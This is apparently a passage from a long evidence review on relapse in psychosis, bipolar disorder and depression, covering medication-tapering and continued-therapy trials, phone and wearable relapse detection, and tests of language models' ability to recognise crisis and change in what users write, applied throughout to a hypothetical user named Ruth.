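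Recent trials have focused more on reducing the dose slowly. In the RADAR trial in England, Moncrieff and colleagues (2023) studied 253 people with schizophrenia or another recurrent psychotic disorder. Half gradually reduced their medication and stopped if they could. After two years, their social functioning was no better than that of those who continued as usual. In the reduction group, 25% had relapsed seriously enough to need hospital care, compared with 13% of those who continued.

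The Dutch HAMLETT trial, which published four-year results in 2025, studied 347 people after a first episode. Some began reducing their medication within months of remission, while others continued for at least another year. Those who reduced early had more relapses and a lower quality of life in the first year, but by the third and fourth years they were functioning better. Those who continued could also reduce their medication after the first year, so the trial compares earlier with later reduction more than stopping with staying on the drug for good.

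The early increase in relapses appears in all of these trials, but the later gain appears in only some. Fading an agent's support could bring a similar gain. Someone who gets through several bad weeks with the help of friends may be better off three years later than someone who went to an agent each time. To test this, a trial would have to run for years and measure outcomes such as work and friendships as well as relapse.

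### Does continuing to talk to someone prevent relapse?

The drug trials can't show whether steady conversation protects anyone. Trials of longer psychological treatment are more relevant, but they compare continuing support only with ending it, so they don't test restarting it at the first warning signs. Gumley's trial did test therapy that responded to warning signs, but it had no group that received the same amount of therapy on a fixed schedule.

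Some of the clearest results in depression come from a 2001 trial by Robin Jarrett and colleagues. The trial included 84 people whose recurrent depression had improved with cognitive therapy. Half received another ten sessions over eight months, while the others had assessments but no more therapy. During those months, 10% of the therapy group relapsed, compared with 31% of the others. Over two years, the extra sessions most helped people whose first depression had come early in life or whose recovery was unstable.

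Jarrett and colleagues (2013) then studied 241 people at higher risk of relapse. Over eight months, about 18% relapsed with continued therapy, the same as with the antidepressant fluoxetine, compared with 33% on a placebo. The advantage faded once treatment stopped, which suggests that continued support can protect people while it lasts but may not afterward. This is a modest argument for sustaining support longer for someone with residual symptoms, like the man who still wakes early twice a week, than for someone who has recovered fully.

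In these trials, trained therapists led structured sessions and taught people to apply what they had learned to new problems. A nightly chat about the day may not teach that. The sessions also took place only about once or twice a month, so the trials do not support the idea that sustaining support means talking every day.

Researchers have also tested how long specialist services for early psychosis should continue. These services usually last about two years and provide medication, regular contact with a case manager, psychological support and help for families. In Denmark, Albert and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 400 people who had received such care, known as OPUS, to three more years of it or to standard services. The extra years made no significant difference to negative symptoms, the trial's main outcome, although people who stayed in OPUS were more satisfied with their care.

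Malla and colleagues (2017) found a clear benefit in a similar comparison of 220 people in Montreal. Those who kept the specialist service for three more years averaged about 92 weeks free of significant psychotic symptoms, compared with 64 weeks for those who moved to regular care. Chang and colleagues (2015) studied 160 people in Hong Kong and found that a third year of specialist care improved functioning and reduced depressive and negative symptoms. The advantage was gone at follow-up two years after that extra year ended.

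The results probably differ partly because the quality of the care people moved to varied. If standard services in Denmark already provided regular contact, the specialist team had less to add. The trials also measured different outcomes, which makes them hard to compare directly. An agent's users will also differ in how much other support they have. Ruth has a nurse, a sister and a choir, so she might lose little if the agent talked to her less, but someone with no other regular contact could lose much more.

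A few medication trials partly test whether talking support can make up for stopping medication. In a 1987 trial, Carpenter and colleagues gave people who stopped medication extra individual and family support. Over two years, 11 of these 21 people went into hospital, compared with 9 of the 20 who continued their medication. This result is encouraging, but 41 people are far too few to show that the two approaches are equally safe. In Wiedemann's later trial, both groups had family therapy, but people who stopped their medication still relapsed far more often. There is no good reason to expect an agent's support to replace antipsychotic medication, and a user who is thinking of stopping it should talk to the doctor who prescribes it.

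### What carries over to an agent?

The size of the risk in these trials does not apply to conversational support. The body adapts to an antipsychotic, and stopping one abruptly raises the risk of relapse more than tapering it does, so withdrawal itself may have caused some of the relapses. Ending regular conversations has no comparable effect on brain chemistry, although a lonely person may well find it distressing. The trials also tested a treatment that already had strong evidence of preventing relapse. Nobody has established that ordinary conversation with an agent prevents relapse, and if it doesn't, fading it would not double anyone's risk.

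The reasons for fading are different too. Psychiatrists wanted to spare people weight gain and movement disorders, whereas too much support from an agent might take up time, crowd out friends or leave someone less confident in coping alone. Almost everyone in the trials of intermittent treatment had schizophrenia or a related disorder, so applying the results to Ruth's bipolar disorder, or to recurrent depression, also means assuming that they hold for other diagnoses.

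Gaebel and colleagues suggest that medication may have protected their patients so effectively that some had little occasion to practise other ways of coping with stress, and so had less to fall back on when it stopped. An agent that always calmed Ruth down after a row at work could leave her in a similar position. If so, a relapse after fading might mean that the agent had done too much for her beforehand, or had withdrawn before she had learned to manage such evenings herself. It wouldn't necessarily mean that she needed the agent permanently.

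An agent can also respond faster than a clinic, because it can resume daily conversations as soon as Ruth reports two short nights, without waiting for an appointment or for a drug to take effect. But if talking to the agent mainly serves to get her to ring the nurse, how soon she gets treatment still depends on how quickly the nurse can see her.

The most important difference from the drug trials is that an agent monitors Ruth through the same conversations that support her. In the better trials, staff kept seeing people every week or two after they stopped their medication. If the agent talks to Ruth less, it has fewer chances to notice a problem. Suppose her warning signs begin two weeks before a relapse. A weekly conversation would fall within that period at least once, but a monthly one would miss it about half the time. The agent could avoid this by giving less advice and reassurance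 while still asking briefly about the signs on her list every week.

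## Can phones and wearables detect a coming relapse?

Phones and wearables can detect changes before some relapses, but not yet reliably enough for an agent to act on their data alone. In two studies of psychosis, unusual days were about twice as common in the month before a relapse as at other times. Most unusual days were still not followed by a relapse, because far more days fall outside that month than within it.

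In passive sensing, a device collects data such as movement, sleep or phone use without asking the person anything. Ruth's agent learns about a short night only if she mentions it, but a sleep-tracking ring would record it either way.

### From sensor data to an alert

*Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data* (Adler, Ben-Zeev and colleagues, 2020) used data from CrossCheck, a US study that gave people with schizophrenia and related disorders an Android phone for a year. The phone logged movement, location, calls, texts, app use and screen use. It also detected nearby conversations through its microphone, and software estimated sleep from movement, light, sound and screen use.

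The software then has to learn what is usual for each person, score how far new data depart from it, and raise an alert when the score crosses a threshold. This is called anomaly detection. Suppose that over four ordinary weeks, Ruth averages seven hours of sleep a night, with a standard deviation of one hour, and two phone unlocks after midnight, with a standard deviation of two. For each new night, the software works out how many standard deviations each number is from her average, squares both results, adds them, and takes the square root to get the score. It raises an alert if the score is above 3.

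| Night | Sleep | Unlocks after midnight | Score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary late night | 6 hours | 4 | √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 | No |
| Week of the school play | 5 hours | 7 | √(2² + 2.5²) = 3.2 | Yes |
| Start of a mania | 4.5 hours | 8 | √(2.5² + 3²) = 3.9 | Yes |

The alert in the week of the school play is a false alarm. A threshold of 3.5 would prevent it, but could also miss a manic episode that began more mildly. If the two measures were normally distributed and independent, about 1% of nights, or about four a year, would score above 3 by chance even if nothing in Ruth's life changed. But short nights and late phone use tend to go together, so this simple score partly counts the same bad night twice.

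Adler and colleagues used a more elaborate version, training a neural network to compress and reconstruct data from ordinary days. They assumed it would reconstruct unusual behaviour less accurately. Their score accounted for measures that rise and fall together, and they set a separate threshold for each person.

Eighteen of the 60 people relapsed. The best model flagged a median of 25% of days in the month before a relapse and 12% of other days. Results varied greatly from person to person. The researchers chose each person's threshold using some of the data from before that person's relapses. An agent with a new user wouldn't have those data, so it would probably do worse.

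### What the 2026 review found

*Using AI to Detect Psychosis Relapse* (Ghelfi, Healy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 10 studies that used machine learning. Six used smartphones, and others used smartwatches, Facebook posts or internet searches. Only one used audiovisual recordings of interviews.

In the review, sensitivity ranged from 25% to 77%, and the area under the curve from 0.63 to 0.78. The area is roughly how often a model would score a relapse day above an ordinary day, so guessing would give 0.5. The pooled result for questionnaires, 0.72, is within the range for sensors. Sensors therefore have no clear advantage over asking people, although the studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

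The review's abstract also gives a range of 0.06 to 0.88 for "specificity (or precision)", which combines two different measures. The reported specificities run from 71% to 88%. The 6% is the precision, or positive predictive value, of a model by Lamichhane and colleagues. That model detected 77% of the periods near a relapse, the top of the review's sensitivity range, but about 94 of every 100 alerts were wrong. Only 3.7% of the data came from near a relapse, so random alerts would have been right almost 4% of the time.

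The sensitivity range leaves out a smartwatch study of only seven patients, in which the model detected 99% of relapse data. When the researchers tested the model on 30 other people, sensitivity fell to 85%. No other study in the review tested its model on a separate group.

The 10 studies also overlap heavily. Four used data from CrossCheck and three from e-Prevention, a Greek smartwatch project. *Utility of Consumer-Grade Wearable Devices for Inferring Physical and Mental Health Outcomes*, a wider review of severe mental illness, found similar overlap, with 23 papers coming from 12 studies. A new paper on CrossCheck data may improve the analysis, but it can't show whether the method works for other people.

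Some tests make a model look better than it is. If researchers split days at random into training and test sets, a model might train on Ruth's Tuesday and Thursday and then classify her Wednesday. In real use, it wouldn't have Thursday's data yet. Ghelfi and colleagues note that studies that avoided this problem had more modest results. But some false alarms may have been partly right. In one of the Facebook studies, researchers checked patients' clinical notes and found that many of the apparent false alarms coincided with a real decline in health.

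### How few relapses the models rest on

The review covers only machine learning, which probably explains why it omits two important studies that used statistical anomaly detection. The table lists them with Adler's study and a wearable study from 2025. Each team counted its results differently, so readers can't use the last column to rank the studies.

| Study | Patients | Patients who relapsed | Main result |
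|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and colleagues | 60 | 18 | 25% of days before a relapse flagged, and 12% of other days |
| Henson and colleagues | 63 | About 26 | 89% of people who relapsed had an alert |
| Cohen and colleagues | 76 | 20 | 7% of alerts came in the month before a relapse |
| Yan and colleagues | 10 | 10 | Area under the curve of 0.63 for telling relapse days from others |

*Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia* (Henson, D’Mello and colleagues, 2021) had the most impressive results. The researchers collected phone data and survey answers from 63 people with schizophrenia and 27 healthy volunteers. Single anomalies were too common to be useful (73 of the 90 people had at least one), so the researchers counted an alert only when two kinds of behaviour, such as sleep and movement, were unusual on the same day. Sensitivity was 89%, specificity was 75%, and 60% of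 the people with an alert relapsed.

However, none of these relapses led to a hospital admission. In most, a clinician or the medical notes reported worse symptoms or a need for more care. The published percentages imply that about 26 of the 63 patients relapsed, although they contributed only about four months of data on average. Such a high relapse rate makes alerts more likely to be correct. If only 5% of people had relapsed, about 16% of alerts would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

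Including healthy volunteers, by contrast, lowered the share of alerts that were right. They accounted for 11 of the 39 people with an alert, possibly because many were students with irregular schedules. Some relapses also had no exact date, so the study can't establish how much warning the alerts gave.

Two of the same researchers then tried a similar method with a new and larger team in Boston, Bangalore and Bhopal. *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19* (Cohen, Naslund and colleagues, 2023) reports on 76 patients and 56 healthy volunteers. Twenty patients relapsed, three of them twice. The researchers used a much stricter threshold and analysed the data after collecting them.

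Of the 188 alerts, 13 came in the month before a relapse. Alerts were 2.12 times as frequent in those months as at other times, but 93% of all alerts were false alarms. At least 10 of the 23 relapses had no alert in the month before them, because 13 alerts can have preceded at most 13 relapses.

The 60% and 7% figures can't be compared directly, because Henson's team counted people who ever had an alert, while Cohen's team counted each alert and checked its date. Cohen's count is more relevant to an agent, which would have to decide what to do after every alert. Cohen's study also took place during the pandemic, when lockdowns changed how people moved around and used their phones.

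*Relapse prediction using wearable data through convolutional autoencoders and clustering* (Yan, Speed and Taylor, 2025) analysed smartwatch data from the e-Prevention project. The project had recruited 37 patients, but only 10 had enough consistent data to analyse. Those 10 contributed 2,699 days of data, including 560 relapse days, but they are too few to show how well the method works across different people.

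Sleep data worked better than data from the whole day. One patient's heart rate during sleep averaged about 79 beats per minute when the patient was well and 88 during relapse, but it did not differ significantly when the patient was awake. Daytime activity may hide small changes in heart rate. Yan and colleagues tried eight combinations of data and method, and the 0.63 is from the one that performed best in the final test, so it may be slightly too high. The model was also detecting days on which the patient had already relapsed, so it may not give any advance warning.

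In an earlier pilot study, *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring* (2024), 15 patients used a phone app for three months. Anomalies were 71% more common around relapse, but that figure is based on even fewer relapses, only three.

### Can sensors detect a personal signature?

Four people in CrossCheck relapsed more than once, so Adler and colleagues could check whether the same changes preceded each relapse. In one person, phone unlocks, incoming calls and time spent in conversation rose before relapse. Sleep times were also unusual, but not always in the same direction. According to the clinical notes for one relapse, the person had been making music, sleeping less at night and sleeping more during the day.

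The phone data sometimes conflicted with the notes. One man's phone data suggested that he slept longer before all three of his relapses, but the notes describe difficulty sleeping before the second and almost no sleep before the third. A woman's phone detected more conversations before each of her three relapses, but she had mostly stopped speaking by the time clinicians saw her during the second. Her phone may have picked up other people's voices, or she may have talked more at first and then fallen silent.

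Ruth's plan could cause the same kind of error. At her warning level, she leaves her phone in the kitchen overnight. Software that estimates sleep from her phone could record a good night's sleep because the kitchen was dark and quiet, just as she became manic. A ring would avoid this problem, but the agent should still ask her how she slept.

Phones can sometimes detect a change that is much easier to interpret. *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring* describes a patient who suddenly stopped spending time at their usual main location, probably their home, as the first psychotic symptoms appeared. An agent wouldn't need a complicated model to recognize that this change was worth asking about.

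### Bipolar disorder

Passive sensing could be especially useful for mania, because people may not recognise or report it. Halabi, Alda and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, cite research in which fewer than a quarter of patients recognised that they had ever had a manic or hypomanic episode, while over 80% recognised their past depressions.

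Halabi and colleagues followed 178 people with bipolar disorder in Canada for an average of about 18 months. Participants wore an Oura ring, which tracks sleep and activity. They rated their mood, energy and anxiety daily and completed a mania questionnaire weekly. Forty-three people had at least one period with a high mania score.

The ring data distinguished these periods from times when people were well, with an area under the curve of 0.91, close to the 0.93 for daily self-ratings. Sleep data alone also reached 0.91. These results are much better than those for psychosis, but the task was easier. The model used data from the same week as the questionnaire, so it detected symptoms that were already present. The analysis also excluded weeks of depression and transitional periods, which an agent would need to recognise in real use.

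The study also relied on a questionnaire, so it could have recorded someone as being well when they were hypomanic but didn't recognise or report it. The ring may therefore have matched what people reported without detecting hypomania they missed. To find out, clinicians would need to assess people independently, including those who said they felt fine.

Detecting hypomania in its first week could still help Ruth. If her mania usually builds over several weeks, she might have time to ring the nurse before she lost insight. In earlier work, Halabi's team found that in depressive episodes, activity variability changed about seven days before mood did. They also found that the earliest sign of hypomania was variation in sleep stages and activity.

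Research with phones is at an earlier stage. *Investigating behavioral inertia in passively sensed smartphone parameters to differentiate affective episodes* suggests that shifts in day-to-day patterns of phone use and movement could become markers of mood or instability. It calls for studies during mood episodes and for analyses that separate changes in these patterns from changes in average behaviour. Otherwise, a model might classify a general drop in activity as a more specific warning.

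### Recurrent depression

There is less evidence for recurrent depression. Yan and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Vairavan and others that used up to a year of passive data and self-reports to predict relapse in major depression. The analysis included 50 patients from one clinical trial and 10 from another. Like the psychosis studies, it compared people with their own usual behaviour. The study was too small to show that sensors would work for people with recurrent depression in general.

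The daily restlessness ratings in Smit and Snippe's study are not passive data, because people had to keep answering questions. A sensor can't measure restlessness directly. It might detect more movement at night, but a new baby or a noisy neighbour could also cause that.

Sensors could still help track changes from a person's own baseline. For the man who wakes early twice a week even when he is well, a wearable could count his early mornings and flag a rise to five a week. He would not have to answer the same question every day, but the agent would still need to ask whether he had started a new job or was becoming depressed again.

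### The CONNECT study

CONNECT, a large UK study of psychosis, could address the shortage of recorded relapses. The University of Manchester's *Digital psychosis monitoring system trial launches* (2022) put its cost at £12.5 million. According to its entry in a public study register, ISRCTN's *CONNECT* (2023, updated July 2026), the team plans to recruit 1,100 people who have a schizophrenia spectrum diagnosis and have had an acute episode in the past two years that led to unplanned care.

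Participants wear a Fitbit or smartwatch and carry a smartphone for 12 months. The devices record heart rate, movement, sleep, call activity and approximate location, but not what people say in calls. An app asks about symptoms and mood during the week. Researchers use patient records to decide who has relapsed. They count a relapse only if symptoms are worse for at least a week, either functioning declines or risk increases, and services respond more strongly.

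The team will build its prediction model with data from 800 people and test it on the 300 who join last. This is a much better test than splitting each person's days between training and testing, because the model won't have trained on anyone in the test group. If a fifth of participants relapse within the year, about 220 people will have relapses, including 60 in the test group. That would still be a modest number for testing whether the model works equally well for different kinds of patients, but it is far more than in the earlier studies.

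The first 100 participants also took part in a comparison of devices, reported in *Evaluating Wearable Devices for Remote Monitoring in Psychosis* (Bladon, Ainsworth and colleagues, 2026). According to ISRCTN, the team kept the Fitbit and Apple Watch but stopped using the Samsung Galaxy Watch because it recorded too little good-quality data. A developer who assumes that any watch will work could have the same problem.

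*Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* (Eisner, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) reported that CONNECT's prediction algorithm was still in development. The study was still recruiting in July, and people can join until the end of December (Greater Manchester Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust, *CONNECT*). It should finish in July 2028. It won't use alerts to change anyone's care, so even an accurate model would need another trial to test whether acting on its alerts prevents relapses.

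### What could sensors add to an agent?

A sensor feed could first give an agent a baseline. If Ruth wore a sleep-tracking ring for several weeks while well, the agent would know how much her sleep normally varied without questioning her every morning. It would need to update this baseline after a new job or a change of medication, but not so quickly that it treated a gradual decline as normal.

Passive sensing could also provide information when Ruth stopped writing. In Cohen's study, phones collected about 57% of the expected passive data, which left large gaps, but people completed only 28.5% of the expected surveys. If Ruth was still sleeping normally and going to choir, she might just need the agent less, but if she began sleeping far fewer hours, the agent would have a reason to contact her.

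Sometimes the sensors would also stop sending data because a battery had run out or Ruth had taken off the ring. A gap in the data may not be a useful warning by itself. Among the four people in Adler's study who relapsed more than once, hours with no phone data were no more common on flagged days before relapse than on other days. The agent could ask Ruth whether the ring was still working before it treated the gap as a sign of illness.

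An agent could respond to most sensor alerts with a short question. After two nights of little sleep, it could ask Ruth whether she felt tired in the morning. Her answer would help distinguish a week of rehearsals from the start of mania, which her hours of sleep alone could not do.

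## Can a conversational agent recognise the signs in what a user says?

The AI language models that write a conversational agent's replies can often recognise a crisis when a user describes it openly. They are worse at picking up hints, and some treat ordinary distress as illness. The tests closest to relapse prediction all measured something easier, so they can't show whether an agent would predict Ruth's next manic episode.

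### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

A developer who claims that an agent "detects mental illness" could mean any of these:

| Task | What it would mean for Ruth | How a researcher could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting an open crisis | She writes that she wants to die, and the agent recognises this | Ask a clinician to read the same message |
| Classifying a disorder | The agent reads two weeks of her diary and judges that she is depressed | Compare the judgement with an interview or questionnaire |
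| Noticing change | The agent recognises that she is writing faster and boasting more than last month | Ask a clinician to read both months |
| Predicting relapse | The agent warns in March of a mania that begins in April | Wait until April |

A model could spot crises, classify disorders and notice change, and still predict relapse poorly, because most changes in what people write aren't followed by one. Most of the signs on Ruth's list are also much milder than a crisis. If she mentions two nights of little sleep and how bright the colours are, a system built to detect suicide risk would correctly ignore this.

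### Open crises and the hints before them

Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, tested whether models can pick up hints of a crisis. Their test, CRADLE-Dialogue, has 600 conversations between a user and a listener, such as a friend or a doctor. GPT-5 wrote the conversations from Reddit posts, many of them about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, sexual violence or child abuse. Four mental health professionals then labelled the earliest ambiguous hint of a crisis in the user's messages as an "alert", and the message that made the type of crisis explicit as a "confirm".

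One user wrote, "I'm officially 100 days clean today." The clinicians labelled the message an alert about the past because the milestone implies an earlier crisis, although the user doesn't say what kind. All six models shown in the published example missed the alert.

Researchers usually report such results as an F1 score, which combines recall (another name for sensitivity) and precision (another name for positive predictive value):

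F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that found every crisis and raised no false alarms would score 1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.70 when it only had to label the whole conversation correctly. When it also had to put each label on the right message, it scored 0.57, the best result of any model. That score implies that it found about 63% of the clinicians' labels and that about 52% of its own labels were right.

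Alerts were the hardest category for every model. One model, gpt-oss-120b, gave no label to 127 of the 237 alerts. Other models labelled these uncertain messages as a specific crisis, most often a passive wish to be dead. Qwen2.5-72B flagged about a quarter of the user messages in which the clinicians had found nothing, and an agent that behaved this way would ask Ruth about suicide several times a week.

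The models also confused past and present. When one user said of an ex-partner, "He was abusing me", the models labelled the abuse as past, although the conversation made it clear that it was continuing. Ruth will sometimes talk about her last mania, perhaps because the school play reminds her of it. An agent that relied on her verb tenses could raise an alert about an episode that ended years ago, or ignore one that had just begun.

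Clinicians also disagreed about some of these messages, so a perfect score may not be possible. The models tested are no longer the newest, and Byun and colleagues raised a model's score for labelling the right message from 0.44 to 0.51 by training it on similar conversations. But GPT-5 wrote the conversations, so they may not reflect how people disclose a crisis, and none of the labels covered mania, psychosis or slowly returning depression.

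### Long conversations

Someone who talks to an agent every evening builds up a long record. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) tested how a long conversation affects the detection of suicidal thoughts. They registered their plan before starting, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results.

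The researchers took 400 statements that clinicians had checked, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not. They inserted them into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones, at points from the start to 200 turns in. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then made the same yes-or-no judgement.

The clinicians' average F1 score was 0.86 both at the beginning and after 200 turns. Scores fell in every family of models as the conversation got longer, even among the larger and newer models, which did better than the others. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored above the clinicians at 200 turns. The decline in the models' scores is a reason to distrust a safety test that uses only short exchanges, because the same model may do worse after months of use.

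Kalinich and colleagues also tested 12 of the best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. The decline in scores depended on the conversation's content as well as its length, and was largest after adversarial material. Repeating the original instructions recovered about 89% of the lost performance in therapy conversations, but only 38% in adversarial ones.

A developer could use this result by giving a separate copy of the model only the latest messages and fresh instructions. That should work well for a sentence such as "I don't want to be here any more", which is alarming whatever came before it, but it would work badly for Ruth's warning signs, because a copy given only tonight's messages can't detect that she is sleeping less than last month.

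### Interviews about faint symptoms

The closest test of early signs of psychosis is *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026), which gave 11 models transcripts of research interviews with 373 people, most of them at clinical high risk of psychosis. People at high risk typically have mild or brief experiences that resemble psychotic symptoms, such as hearing their name called when nobody is there, but don't have a psychotic disorder. The models scored the severity and frequency of up to 15 kinds of symptom, and the researchers used the scores to decide whether each person met the criteria for high risk.

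The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, was right 80% of the time. The published figures imply that about 63% of the assessments met the criteria, so a model that labelled every assessment high-risk would have been right about 63% of the time. Llama correctly labelled 93% of the assessments that met the criteria as high-risk (its sensitivity), but it also gave that label to 42% of those that didn't (a specificity of 58%).

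Most models overestimated mild symptoms, which is a serious problem for an agent looking for early warning signs, because most of those signs are mild. Two of the researchers examined the 15 cases in which the model's scores were furthest from the human ratings. In eight of them, the model had treated a normal experience as a symptom. For example, a person who was worried because someone was bullying them could get a high score for suspiciousness. If Ruth said that her head teacher was trying to get rid of her, an agent would need to find out whether that was true before it counted the remark as a sign.

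The study excluded anyone who had ever had a psychotic disorder, so nobody in it was at risk of relapse. It compared people at high risk with healthy volunteers, and telling those two groups apart is easier than telling a coming relapse from two weeks of anxiety. On the other hand, Zhu and colleagues used only models they could run on their own computers, to protect the participants' privacy, and they expect the strongest commercial models to do better.

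These models also worked from answers to an interviewer's questions, whereas Ruth mostly talks to her agent about whatever she chooses. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, a model typically rated symptoms more accurately from semi-structured interviews than from open ones, likely in part because people don't mention guilt or strange sounds unless somebody asks. So an agent would probably learn more by going through Ruth's list with her once a week than by searching for the signs in her stories about school.

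Free writing can still indicate whether someone is depressed. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, includes a 2024 study by Shin and colleagues of 91 people who kept a diary in an app for two weeks. After further training by the researchers, GPT-3.5 was about 90% accurate at identifying who scored above the cut-off on a depression questionnaire. The model was detecting current depression rather than predicting who would soon become depressed.

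### Change in one person over time

A model has to compare messages from the same person to notice change. Teams practised this at CLPsych 2026, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology with an annual contest on shared data. *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which teams searched people's social media posts for "moments of change".

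*Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* (2026) defines two kinds of change in its instructions to a model. A "switch" is a sudden, substantial change in well-being between one post and the next. In an "escalation", the person's mood gradually becomes more extreme over several posts. Either can be for the better, so an escalation could in principle include the rising mood of early mania as well as a slide into depression.

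*CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language models first labelled the feelings, behaviour, thoughts and desires expressed in each post. Simpler statistical programs then looked for changes in those labels across neighbouring posts. The system's F1 score was 0.572, which put the team fourth and level with the organisers' strongest baseline. When the organisers simply asked a small language model to find the changes, it scored 0.272.

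Part of the CUNY score came from posts written after the one being judged, which a live agent wouldn't have. When the team let its program for detecting escalations also read these later posts and adjusted how many posts it compared, its score for escalations rose from 0.585 to 0.714.

Teams also had to find patterns of improvement or deterioration that recur across people, which would be something like a shared relapse signature. The organisers gave CUNY's patterns zero for both how well they fitted and how often they recurred. One team's failure doesn't prove no such patterns exist, but general lists of early warning signs have also been a poor guide to individuals.

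The contest used data from only 30 Reddit users for training and 10 for testing. People labelled the posts by reading them, and nobody checked whether an escalation led to an episode of illness, so a moment of change could have been the start of a relapse or just a few very bad days.

### What live services have detected

Results from real users exist for two mental health products, though both looked for suicide risk, not relapse. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with an agent called Ash. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

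In a sample of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, a language model judged each conversation four times and flagged it if any judgement suggested suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged 576, of which Ash's safety classifier had already caught 300. Clinicians reviewed the other 276 and confirmed 45 (16%). In a second sample of 10,000 from December, the model flagged a conversation only if at least three of the four judgements suggested suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed 68 conversations from this sample and confirmed 35 (51%).

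The stricter rule probably explains much of this improvement, although the conversations also came from different months. The rule may also have missed more real cases, but clinicians couldn't count missed cases because they read only the flagged conversations.

One Ash user invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the safety classifier didn't flag the messages because they no longer mentioned self-harm. The conversational model interpreted the code correctly and gave the user crisis contacts. This is encouraging for recognising relapse signatures, which are also full of private meanings. A general classifier wouldn't recognise "The colours are back" as a warning sign, but an agent that had read Ruth's plan might.

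The other product, Sona, combines automatic detection with human clinicians. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a trial in which 650 adults completed the first round of questionnaires. The developers instructed Sona to ask directly about safety when indirect signs appeared together, such as hopelessness, withdrawal from other people and sudden calm after depression. After each conversation, a separate language model, Claude Opus 4.7, read the whole transcript and decided whether to alert a clinician.

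Over 30 days, 172 people triggered 284 alerts. Only 50 of the alerts came from conversations, and the rest from a standard question about thoughts of death or self-harm. The difference is another reason for an agent to ask set questions as well as listen, although more alerts don't necessarily mean better detection. Clinicians took less than 12 minutes on average to start trying to contact people after an alert, but they reached only 73 of the 172.

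### The same detector in a very large population

General assistants have far more users than Ash or Sona, and most of those users aren't ill. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that these initial estimates could change materially as its methods improved. They count people who already show possible signs, many of whom may never have been ill before, so these figures are not relapse rates.

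Suppose a detector catches 90% of the people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million weekly users, 700 would have such signs, and the detector would catch 630 of them. It would also flag about 9,990 other people, so about 6% of its alerts would be right. If its specificity were 58%, as Llama-3.3-70B's was in the psychosis interviews, it would raise about 420,000 false alarms. For half the alerts to be right, specificity would have to be about 99.94%.

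OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations. False positives also make the 0.07% estimate uncertain. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, false positives would account for most of that estimate.

An agent's alerts would be right much more often if it checked only people who had given it a relapse plan. If 2% of them were showing signs in a given week, about 65% of the same detector's alerts would be right. Ruth's plan therefore lists the signs to look for and also gives the agent more reason to trust an alert about her.

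Two other figures in OpenAI's announcement concern the quality of a model's replies, not its ability to detect illness. Clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. An updated GPT-5 scored 92% for following OpenAI's guidelines in a set of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. A kind and sensible reply to someone in early mania would score well even if the model had not detected any change in the user.

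### What a live agent doesn't know

Many users will have no record of how they write when they are well. Some people always send six excited messages in a row, while others would do so only at the start of a manic episode. An agent that first talks to a user during a bad month could easily mistake that month for their baseline. It would do better to ask what is normal for them, though a close relative, such as a sister, might answer more accurately than the user.

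The agent may not use what the user has told it, even after a year of conversations. Sona keeps memories about each user, and its classifier can also read up to five summaries of earlier conversations. But this older material can't trigger an alert unless the latest conversation also contains some evidence of risk. That rule is sensible for suicide because it prevents repeated alerts about something the user said months ago. Relapse is different because its signs can build up over weeks without any single conversation seeming alarming. For example, Ruth might sleep six and a half hours a night one week, six the next and five and a half the week after.

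Summaries can also lose important details. When the CUNY team had a model summarise each post before describing how a person had changed, its descriptions were worse than when it read the original posts. The team thinks this happened because the summaries removed fine detail. For example, an agent that stores only "Ruth is busy with the school play" loses the fact that she wrote the message at 2 a.m. and felt wonderful.

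How a model receives earlier messages may also affect whether it recognises the signs. *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conversation pasted into a new prompt differs from the original in the position of the messages and in how concentrated the information is. A model that passes a test in one format may therefore behave differently in the other. The agent could avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping a small dated table of Ruth's own signs, with hours of sleep, choir practices and new projects, and comparing each week with the weeks when she was well.

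The table would have gaps, because people don't talk to an agent on a schedule. Ruth might write every night in November and then not at all until February. She could be well and busy, too depressed to write, or talking to another agent. Sona's classifier reads a transcript after each conversation, so it has nothing to read when someone stops writing. An agent would need a separate rule for silence, which Ruth could set in advance. She might agree to one message after ten days and a text to her sister after three weeks.

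People who still have insight may also leave things out on purpose. If Ruth learns that mentioning short nights always leads to questions about the nurse, she may stop mentioning them. That would be reasonable if she were tired of false alarms, but it would hide the earliest sign on her list from the agent.

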